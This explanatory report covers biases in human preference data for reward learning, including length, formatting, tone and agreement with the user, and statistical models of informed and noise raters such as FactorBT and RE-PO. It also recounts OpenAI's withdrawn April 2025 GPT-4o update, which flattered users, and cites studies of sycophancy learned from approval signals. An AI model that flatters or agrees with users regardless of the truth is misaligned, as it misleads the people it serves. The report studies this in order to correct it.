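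Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how a leaderboard can treat random and shared errors differently. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users whose choices looked arbitrary. In May 2026, it found two shared biases in votes from a new kind of session. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena kept those votes and added a term for each bias to its regression. Adjusting for style was already routine by then, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-adjusted ranking as the default view of the text leaderboard in late October 2026. But the size of a bias can depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

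A preference for the left-hand answer is an error, since an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality. Length is harder to judge because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. LMSYS acknowledges that its regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate: two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled the models' failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

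Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the answer as constant as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, for example by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. The model then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one, so that both answers in a pair showed traces of machine rewriting. They made such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

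People did not generally favor the exaggerated versions. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with reward model preference. Lists were an exception, because people chose them about as often as reward models did. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn modest patterns like these into much stronger preferences.

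The experiment suggests that careful readers don't value padding for its own sake, but it may understate the bias of ordinary raters. The participants had to justify each choice in writing and knew that careless submissions would be rejected, while voters on public sites face no such requirement. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

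Length bias also varies between datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. A developer who applied Arena's length adjustment to such data could overcorrect. Reward models can show the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on correct math answers of different lengths and finds that an older model rewards wordiness while some leading ones penalize it.

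### Cheerful and confident tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's regression to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. An AI model classified each chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for length, formatting and emoji, the effect of tone was much smaller, with a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone compared with 0.238 for length.

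Developers can exploit tastes like these. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Evidence on the effect of a confident tone is thinner. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's statements. They accepted 59% of a set of wrong statements when the AI made them plainly, and 34% when the researchers added hedges. Because the researchers hedged only wrong statements in this condition, it doesn't show whether people would also penalize a correct answer for sounding unsure. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the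 errors it hedged and by 18 points on correct statements, but neither change was statistically significant. If the drop on correct statements is real, raters who prefer confident answers would teach a model not to express justified uncertainty.

AI judges may have the opposite bias and favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* analyzes VLFeedback, a dataset in which the AI model GPT-4V rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore replace one shared bias with another.

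### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is only an error when the user is wrong or the evidence is unclear, so a useful measurement has to account for what the user said. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did this for three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers picked the more helpful answer; Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers; and votes from Chatbot Arena. An AI grader classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a sample of 299 answers, the AI grader matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time.

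The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but many pairs were equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, for example, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Leaving out the equal pairs makes these results easier to compare with those for other features:

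| Feature | Data | How often the answer with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | Reward model training data | 66% |
| Very positive tone, against neutral | Chatbot Arena | 64% |
| Agreement with the user | HH-RLHF | 59% |
| Agreement with the user | Chatbot Arena | 59% |
| Jargon | Reward model training data | 54% |
| Agreement with the user | Community Alignment | 52% |

None of these comparisons holds quality fixed, so they are not pure measures of bias.

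In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' breakdown of Chatbot Arena, the gap in favor of agreement was 14 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but 23 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. For Chatbot Arena, this makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. In Community Alignment, the gap for such invalid claims was −2 points, so raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back. The difference may arise because Arena's voters are usually judging replies to their own messages, so any flattery is aimed at them.

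The controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues fit this explanation. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, but they were reading replies to someone else's opinions. AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

Sycophancy may be hard to remove by deleting bad labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO training on 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons made a model as sycophantic as training on the full dataset, which was more than three times as large. This suggests that the sycophancy didn't come from a small batch of comparisons.

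### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

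Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It did not say how much each change contributed, so the episode is good evidence that approval signals can help push a model toward flattery but doesn't show how large their effect was.

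OpenAI's checks before release failed because most of them either didn't measure sycophancy or had the same bias. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' approval.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

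A larger trial would not have helped if the additional users also preferred responses that agreed with them. The testers were a small informed group whose judgment differed from the crowd's, and OpenAI had no measurement showing that it should trust them.

### Errors that shift with working conditions

A taste for lists or flattery may be fairly stable, but raters' judgment could also change with their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labelers, who see violent and abusive material, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

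Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how a modest effect could survive averaging. If raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's share of the vote rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. Training can magnify this effect. With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, the added 0.12 multiplies the finished model's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the alternative by 3.3.

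The 3-point shift is the same whether or not raters' states are independent, as long as strain is equally common. If raters in the same workplace are affected together, the data become less informative than they look. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. These inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

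They propose looking for changes over time. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's choices should drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and raters who share working conditions should shift together. Choices that stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions would count against it. Their most direct prediction, which only companies that hold the raters' work histories can check, is that the preference for unconditional validation grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing material.

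If raters drift this way, a single reliability score per rater would be misleading, because someone who judged well in March could be a noise rater by June. Developers would need to keep rater identities and timestamps with the labels to notice the change.

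## Writing the model of informed and noise raters

To separate quality from length or flattery, a modeler first has to write down how each of them affects a rater's choice. Most of the parts come straight from Glosten and Milgrom's market:

| In the market | In preference data |
|---|---|
| The value of a share | The quality of an answer or, for a pair, the reward gap |
| An order to buy or sell | A comparison, in which a rater chooses answer A or answer B |
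| The informed share of customers | The informed share of judgments |
| The market maker, or dealer | The reward learner, meaning the procedure that fits the reward model |
| The price | The learned reward |

A learned reward is an estimate of quality based on the comparisons, just as a price is the dealer's estimate of value based on the orders. The dealer sees many orders for one share, but a reward learner may get only one judgment per pair. It compensates by predicting rewards from the text of the answers, so a judgment about one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. This extends an expert's knowledge to questions no expert has judged, but it also extends a rater's preference for longer answers.

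In the simplest version of the market, informed customers always trade in the right direction. Informed raters make mistakes when two answers are close, so it is more realistic to let them follow the Bradley–Terry model. With Δ for the reward gap $r_A - r_B$, the chance that rater $k$ prefers A is then

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \alpha_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\alpha_k)\,q_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of rater $k$'s judgments that track quality, and $q_k$ is the chance that the rater picks A on the remaining judgments. Some raters may always track quality ($\alpha_k = 1$) while the rest never do ($\alpha_k = 0$), or each rater may track it only some of the time. In both cases, the informed share is the average of $\alpha_k$ over all judgments.

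Economists routinely fit mixtures of this kind to real markets. In 1996 Easley and colleagues introduced a measure called the probability of informed trading (PIN). *ForesightFlow* (2026) explains that PIN treats each day's orders as a mix of informed and uninformed flows and estimates the informed fraction by maximum likelihood.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trading model fitted to AI feedback data. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) has the closest method. It treats informed and noise traders as hidden types, but its data are prices and volumes from prediction markets. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) uses the most similar vocabulary, distinguishing informed from uninformed workers in crowd labeling, but it doesn't use a trading model.

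People who study crowdsourcing and reward learning know this mathematics by other names. They differ mainly in what they assume a rater does when not judging by quality.

### Noise that ignores the content

The simplest assumption is that noise raters pick either reply with equal probability, so $q_k = 1/2$. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption about paid raters, who judge each comparison either carefully or at random. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) makes it about chatbot users who are shown two replies and asked to pick one. It assigns each user a single level of attentiveness.

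Both papers, however, model a careful rater's choice as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If 70% of people prefer the longer answer, a perfectly careful rater prefers it 70% of the time. These models can therefore separate careful raters from careless ones, but they count a shared bias as part of the signal.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced the flip model, which they call Crowd-BT. A rater arrives at the right preference, in the Bradley–Terry sense, and reports it with probability $\eta_k$. Otherwise the rater reports the opposite:

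$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

A perfect rater has $\eta_k$ near 1, and a spammer has $\eta_k$ of 0.5, which makes the spammer's choices drop out of the calculation. A rater with $\eta_k$ near 0 is malicious or has misread the instructions. If a rater marks the worse answer every time, the modeler can reverse the labels and learn as much from them as from an expert's.

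When $\eta_k$ is at least 0.5, the flip model and the coin-flip model are equivalent, with $\alpha_k = 2\eta_k - 1$. Half of all coin flips come out right, so reversing 30% of judgments has the same effect as flipping a coin on 60% of them. When the reward gap is very large, the chance of choosing the better answer approaches $\eta_k$. In the dealer's example, $\eta$ corresponds to the share of orders that went in the right direction. With 30% of customers informed, that share was 65%, so $\eta$ is 0.65.

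The scaled model takes a different approach and multiplies the reward gap by a number that belongs to the rater:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_k \Delta)$$

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets $\beta_k$ range from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for a random one to −1 for an adversarial one. This $\beta_k$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that DPO uses for its drift penalty. The nearest trading model is Kyle's, in which the insider's order grows in proportion to the difference between the value and the expected price. A rater has only one vote of fixed size, but under the scaled model that vote is more likely to be correct when the gap between the two responses is larger.

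If every rater has a $\beta_k$ of either 1 or 0, the scaled model also reduces to a mix of informed raters and coin flippers. The two models describe partly reliable raters differently. The table compares two raters who both choose the better answer 62% of the time when the gap is 1.

| Reward gap | Scaled model, β = 0.5 | Flip model, η = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 82% | 74% |
| 6 | 95% | 76% |

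The scaled model suits a rater who misses subtle differences but notices a glaring error. The flip model suits a rater who leaves a fixed fraction of the answers unread, and so gets obvious comparisons wrong almost as often as moderately hard ones. A modeler can test which model fits better by including some obvious comparisons.

The choice also affects the reward gaps that plain Bradley–Terry training learns from such raters. If everyone has a $\beta_k$ of 0.4, training shrinks every reward gap to 40% of its true size. A developer can undo that by reducing the drift penalty in the same proportion. If everyone instead flips a coin on 60% of comparisons, the fitted gap can never exceed log(1.4/0.6), or 0.85. A true gap of 3 comes out as 0.76 and a true gap of 6 as 0.84, so the language model gets almost no extra reward for an excellent answer over a merely good one.

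Reliability and reward are hard to separate in the scaled model, because only their product affects the choices. Shejole and colleagues point out that doubling all the rewards and halving every $\beta_k$ changes no prediction, so they fix the scale of the rewards by convention, which is harmless.

The sign of $\beta_k$ is a more serious problem, because reversing every reward and the sign of every $\beta_k$ also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well if the reliable experts are adversaries and the adversaries are reliable. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use the scaled model to train simulated robots from several experts' comparisons, some deliberately reversed. They choose the signs by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. If human raters mostly favor length, that assumption could select the wrong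 signs.

### Noise that follows a cue

None of these models has a place for length, position or tone. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, added one. They worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, and their model, FactorBT, lets the noise depend on features of the comparison that should not affect the result:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \alpha_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(b_k \cdot x)$$

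Here $x$ lists the features. In the experiments, an entry is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if there is no difference. The entries of $b_k$ measure how strongly rater $k$ reacts to each feature. When the two answers have the same features, $b_k \cdot x$ is 0 and the noise becomes a coin flip, so the coin-flip model is a special case of FactorBT.

Bugakova and colleagues argue that Crowd-BT treats biased raters as random, giving them an $\eta_k$ near 0.5. That reasonably describes a few people who always click on the left. But if most raters favor length, their choices agree with one another, and Crowd-BT can instead fit rewards that rise with length and treat the biased majority as reliable.

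To test FactorBT, Bugakova and colleagues took 13,856 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read and added simulated raters who always chose the first passage. Only FactorBT's ranking remained stable as the number of simulated raters rose to match the number of real ones. A second test used pages of search results and added simulated raters, half of whom favored the left-hand page and half Yandex's. In that test, Crowd-BT looked steadier than FactorBT, even though Crowd-BT has no term for bias, and the researchers did not determine why.

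FactorBT assumes that the modeler knows in advance which features are irrelevant. This assumption holds for position but not always for length. A developer can also balance out a preference for the left-hand answer by showing each pair in both orders, but this does not correct for a preference for longer answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has a good short answer and a longer one that is worse by a reward gap of 1. The informed share is 0.4. The noise raters favor length with strength 2, which means that $b_k \cdot x$ is 2 in favor of the longer answer. An informed rater chooses the longer, worse answer with probability σ(−1), or 27%, and a noise rater chooses it with probability σ(2), or 88%. Over all raters, the probability is

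$$0.4 \times 0.269 + 0.6 \times 0.881 = 0.636$$

So 64% of raters choose the worse answer, and plain Bradley–Terry training ranks it above the better one by log(0.636/0.364), or 0.56. If the noise raters flip coins instead, the probability is

$$0.4 \times 0.269 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.408$$

and only 41% choose the worse answer. The learned gap shrinks from 1 to 0.37, but the order survives.

The same noise raters also distort comparisons that training ranks correctly. If the better answer is the longer one, they exaggerate its lead:

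| Who makes the judgments | Choose the better answer | Learned gap (true gap: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed raters only | 73% | 1.00 |
| 40% informed, 60% flip coins | 59% | 0.37 |
| 40% informed, 60% favor length, better answer is longer | 82% | 1.52 |
| 40% informed, 60% favor length, better answer is shorter | 36% | −0.56 |

If the noise raters choose by coin flip, the better answer wins at any informed share above zero, given enough judgments. With this length bias, the short answer wins only if the informed share exceeds 62%. When 60% of raters are noise raters, making the long answer worse wouldn't help, because even if every informed rater rejected it, the noise raters alone would give it 0.6 × 0.881, or 53% of the choices.

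A modeler who knows the informed share and the strength of the bias can recover the true gap. The short answer received 36.4% of the choices. Noise raters account for 0.6 × 0.119, or 7.2 percentage points, and the informed 40% account for the other 29.2. So 73% of informed raters chose the short answer, which corresponds to a gap of 1. The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. A modeler who assumes an informed share of 0.5 gets a gap of 0.44 from the same choices, and one who assumes 0.3 gets 2.67.

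### Bias within an informed judgment

FactorBT assumes that a rater responds either to quality or to the cue on any one comparison. A rater might instead weigh both at once, as someone does who notices a mistake but forgives it because the answer is so thorough. Shejole and colleagues describe a model of this kind called BARP, from 2024, which adds the bias to the reward gap:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta + \theta_k)$$

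where $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias in favor of the type of item that A belongs to, such as long answers. The terms for style in Chatbot Arena's regression work in the same way, but with one set of biases for all voters.

The two models can agree on one comparison and differ greatly on another. In the worked example, an additive bias of 1.56 shared by all raters would also make 64% of them choose the worse answer. But if the long answer were worse by a gap of 6, only 1% of raters would still choose it under the additive bias, because the difference in quality outweighs the preference for length, while 53% would under FactorBT's mixture. A developer could test which model fits better by showing raters long answers that are obviously wrong. If those answers still win, many raters are ignoring quality, and the mixture describes them better.

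Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *R²LR*, published a model in November that allows for both a biased judgment and a guess. Their annotators are AI models that score edited images from 0 to 5 on qualities such as how well the edit follows the instruction. If $y$ is the score that an edit deserves and $m$ the score that it gets, then

$$P(m \mid y) = \rho\,T(y, m) + (1-\rho)\,G(m)$$

With probability $\rho$, the annotator's score is informative but possibly biased, and the table $T$ gives how often the annotator reports each score for each deserved score. Otherwise the annotator guesses, and $G$ gives how often they guess each score, regardless of what the edit deserves. A harsh annotator who gives 3 to every edit that deserves 4 is still useful because the modeler can correct the score, but no correction can make a guess useful. To learn to tell informative scores from guesses, Huang and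 colleagues use 20,000 edits that people have scored.

For this approach to handle length bias in comparisons, the table $T$ would have to depend on the answers as well as the instruction. It currently depends only on the instruction, so two edits made from the same instruction share it, and an annotator who marks both down by a point still ranks them correctly. A preference for length raises the score of the longer of two answers to the same question, which can change their ranking.

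### Where the translation breaks

In Glosten and Milgrom's market, informed customers can return to place more orders, and uninformed customers can often choose not to trade. A rater, by contrast, gets one vote on a pair that someone else chose, and often can't skip it. A cardiologist may compare two answers about heart drugs and then two about tax law, and standard training weights both votes equally.

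Raters also have no stake in being right. Kyle's insider earns the difference between the value and the price on every share bought, while a rater paid a flat fee earns the same for either choice. Cai and Li note that chatbot users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently, although they may understand their own questions better than any hired rater would.

Developers can give raters a stake in their work by paying for quality. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues analyze contracts in which a company checks $n$ of a rater's judgments and bases the pay on the result. They measure how far the company's outcome falls short of what it could achieve if it observed quality directly. When pay rises linearly with measured quality, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. When the rater receives one of only two amounts, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Checking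 four times as many judgments thus cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay and to slightly less than half under two-level pay.

Unlike a trader's profit, which depends on the true value, a rater's bonus depends on whatever the company checks, usually agreement with experts or with the rater's own earlier answers. Such a bonus can encourage more effort, but it gives a rater who consistently favors longer responses no reason to stop. It may even make the ratings worse. *Crowd & Prejudice* shows that methods for telling informed from uninformed workers without known answers can lead workers to coordinate on uninformative labels, even when they have better information.

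Nobody profits by correcting the learned reward, because raters have no way to bet against it. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) explains that in a market, traders exploit a market maker who expects to lose on each trade, and competitors undercut one who expects to gain. Raters generally don't see the learned reward, so they can't concentrate their effort where it is most wrong.

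A developer can do some of this work by choosing which pairs to send to which raters. Chen and colleagues' method selects the pair and the rater together, taking into account how uncertain the ranking is and how good the rater seems. It reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the total labeling cost. However, a shared bias can make a reward model confidently wrong, and a method that selects uncertain pairs may miss those mistakes.

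Most comparisons are also never settled. Glosten and Milgrom assume that at some later time, such as just after an earnings announcement, everyone agrees on what the share is worth. A developer can settle a comparison between two programs by running them, but there is usually no similar test for an essay or a piece of advice. Liu and colleagues consider using the finished model's performance instead, but find it a poor substitute because it arrives late, is noisy, and mixes the effects of all the raters together. An error in a reward learner's noise model might therefore never be discovered, whereas a dealer who mistook enthusiasm for information would find out when the company reported its earnings.

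Finally, the dealer knows the probabilities of who arrives, whereas the reward learner has to estimate the informed share from the same choices it uses to estimate quality. Cai and Li give the example of a user who prefers one model's replies to another's 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, in which case the first model gives the better reply 60% of the time. Or the first model may always give the better reply, while the user pays attention only 20% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more votes from that user on those two models can't show which is correct.

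## Estimating reliability from agreement among raters

One user's votes can't show whether the user is inattentive or the two models are closely matched, but several people's votes on the same comparisons often can. If raters make their mistakes independently, agreement beyond chance usually means they can tell which answer is better. A rater who often agrees with the others is probably accurate, and one who agrees with no other rater more than half the time is probably guessing. Statisticians have used this reasoning since the 1970s to score observers without an answer key.

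### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose three raters judge the same large set of comparisons. They pick the better answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The modeler sees only the votes. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, because they are both right on 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2).

| Raters | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
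|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Define a rater's edge as the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones, so that the three edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. When mistakes are independent, each number in the last column is the product of two raters' edges. Multiplying the two numbers that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other raters' edges and leaves the square of rater 1's:

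$$e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

An edge of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two raters, or accuracies of 80% and 70%, so the modeler recovers all three accuracies without knowing the right answer to any comparison. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this formula in weak supervision, the practice of training models on labels from several imperfect sources.

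Two raters would not be enough. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 98% and 75%.

Even with three raters, one ambiguity remains, because a square root can be positive or negative. Raters who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. More votes can't resolve this, so modelers usually assume that raters are better than chance on the whole. They can also use an anchor comparison, whose better answer they know independently of the raters. If all three raters get a single anchor right, that result is 84 times as likely under the higher accuracies as under the lower ones.

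The formula needs a lot of data. With 100 comparisons, the agreement rate of raters 2 and 3 could easily be 57% instead of 62%, and the formula would then give rater 1 an accuracy of 102%. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimate is usually within about two percentage points of the truth. Weak raters make the problem worse. The error bound in *Fast and Three-rious* is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the smallest edge, so halving the weakest rater's edge multiplies the bound by 32.

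Real raters may also be more accurate for some right answers than for others. For example, someone who favors the left-hand answer is more accurate when the better answer is on the left. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allowed for this in a study of patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true response. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, now called a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each report given each possible true response.

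*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that three independent raters are still enough to recover the error rates in this more general case, if the modeler knows how often each answer is the right one. A developer who randomizes which answer goes on the left knows that the left answer is better half the time. However, the guarantee is weaker because the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons.

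Allman, Matias and Rhodes go further in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), building on a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Their result implies that the modeler doesn't need to know how often each answer is better. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely two error rates per rater and how often the left-hand answer is better. Except in special cases, such as a rater who is exactly at chance, only one solution fits, apart from the one that swaps right and wrong.

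All of these results assume that raters' errors are independent. If raters follow the same cue, such as length, they also agree on wrong answers, and these methods overestimate their reliability.

### Estimating answers and raters in turn

Developers often collect only one label per comparison, so they can't calculate agreement between raters directly. They could score the raters against the right answers, but inferring those answers from the labels requires knowing how reliable the raters are. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess about reliability and uses it to estimate the right answers. It then uses those estimates to update the guess, and repeats both steps. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way of finding the best-fitting error rates.

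*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies EM to language model training. It uses the flip model, in which rater $k$ reports the right preference with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite one otherwise. The language model being trained replaces the other raters as the source of evidence about which answer is better. Under DPO, the model's probabilities for the two answers imply a reward gap, which gives the probability $p_i$ that the answer chosen in label $i$ is the better one.

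The first step, expectation, estimates the probability that each label is correct by combining the model's opinion with the rater's record:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The second step, maximization, has two parts. It sets each rater's reliability to the average $w_i$ of that rater's labels:

$$\eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \in \text{labels by } k} w_i$$

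It also trains the language model on the labels, treating each as correct with weight $w_i$ and reversed with weight $1 - w_i$. The improved model then gives new values of $p_i$, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a rater starts with a reliability of 0.9 and gives three labels. Under the model, the rater's choice is probably right in the first case, equally likely to be right or wrong in the second, and very unlikely to be right in the third. The last two columns show how strongly each label moves the model toward the rater's choice.

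| Model's probability that the rater's choice is better | Estimated probability that the label is correct | Push in plain DPO | Push in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The average of the second column is 0.73, so a full update would lower the rater's estimated reliability from 0.9 to 0.73. In practice, Cao and colleagues update the estimate after each small batch of data and move it only a tenth of the way, to 0.88.

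Plain DPO pushes hardest on the labels with the lowest probability under the model, which makes it vulnerable to misclicks. RE-PO cuts the push from the third label by more than two thirds. The push in the last column is $w_i - p_i$, which stays positive as long as the rater's estimated reliability is above one half. A suspicious label from such a rater therefore has less influence but still counts in favor of the rater's choice. Only raters whose estimated reliability falls below one half have their labels reversed. This differs from the description by Cao and colleagues, who say that a low $w_i$ flips the direction of training toward the true preference.

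### RE-PO's results and its calibration assumption

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on two open language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Training data | Language model | Plain DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from UltraFeedback, no rater identities | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
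| Prompts from UltraFeedback, no rater identities | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, 227 raters | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, 227 raters | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

For the data without rater identities, the researchers treated every label as coming from one virtual rater. The gains there must come from discounting individual labels to which the model assigns low probability, not from telling good raters from bad ones. RE-PO also improved three alternatives to DPO on this data, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and method.

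MultiPref, the dataset with two crowd workers and two experts per comparison, is the better test because it identifies the raters. The gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points on MultiPref persisted with a different AI judge. But Jha found that AI judges agree with MultiPref's crowd workers more than with its experts, so a higher score from such a judge is weak evidence that the model has learned what the experts know.

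The seven-point gain in the first row depends heavily on the starting reliability, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.9. When they started with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead, the win rate was about 31%, two to three points above plain DPO.

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the reliability update leads to the rater's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem, however, assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated language model, one whose $p_i$ already match the true preference probabilities. Perfect calibration removes the ambiguity between right and wrong because the model's probabilities already indicate which answers are better.

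A poorly calibrated model distorts the reliability estimates even if it always gives the better answer the higher probability. Suppose one answer is always clearly better and a rater picks it 80% of the time. A calibrated model gives the better answer a probability of 100%, and the update correctly estimates the rater's reliability at 0.8. If the model gives it only 90%, the estimate rises to 0.875, because the update treats some of the rater's mistakes as the result of the model's uncertainty. At 75%, the update treats all of the mistakes this way, and the estimate rises to 1.

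The errors are worse if the starting model prefers the wrong answers. If the model had every preference probability backwards, the update would lead to one minus the rater's true reliability, so a rater who is right 90% of the time would score 0.1. RE-PO would then reverse that rater's labels and train the model further in the wrong direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust incorrect labels. They started from models already trained to follow instructions and report no such failure.

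In a further test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, reversed a known fraction of them at random, and found that RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the actual reliability. This shows that the method can measure random errors, but not how it handles mistakes that many raters share, since the researchers added none.

RE-PO estimated that the preference labels in two examples were very unlikely to be correct. One prompt asked for only a topic number. The preferred answer gave the right number followed by a series of invented exercises, while the rejected answer gave the same number with a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated a 4% chance, approximately, that this label was correct. In the other example, the preferred answer to a question about a pronoun also ran on into unrelated sentences, and the estimate was about 1%. Both labels favored a much longer answer, and RE-PO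 could identify them as suspect because the model didn't favor the longer answer in these cases.

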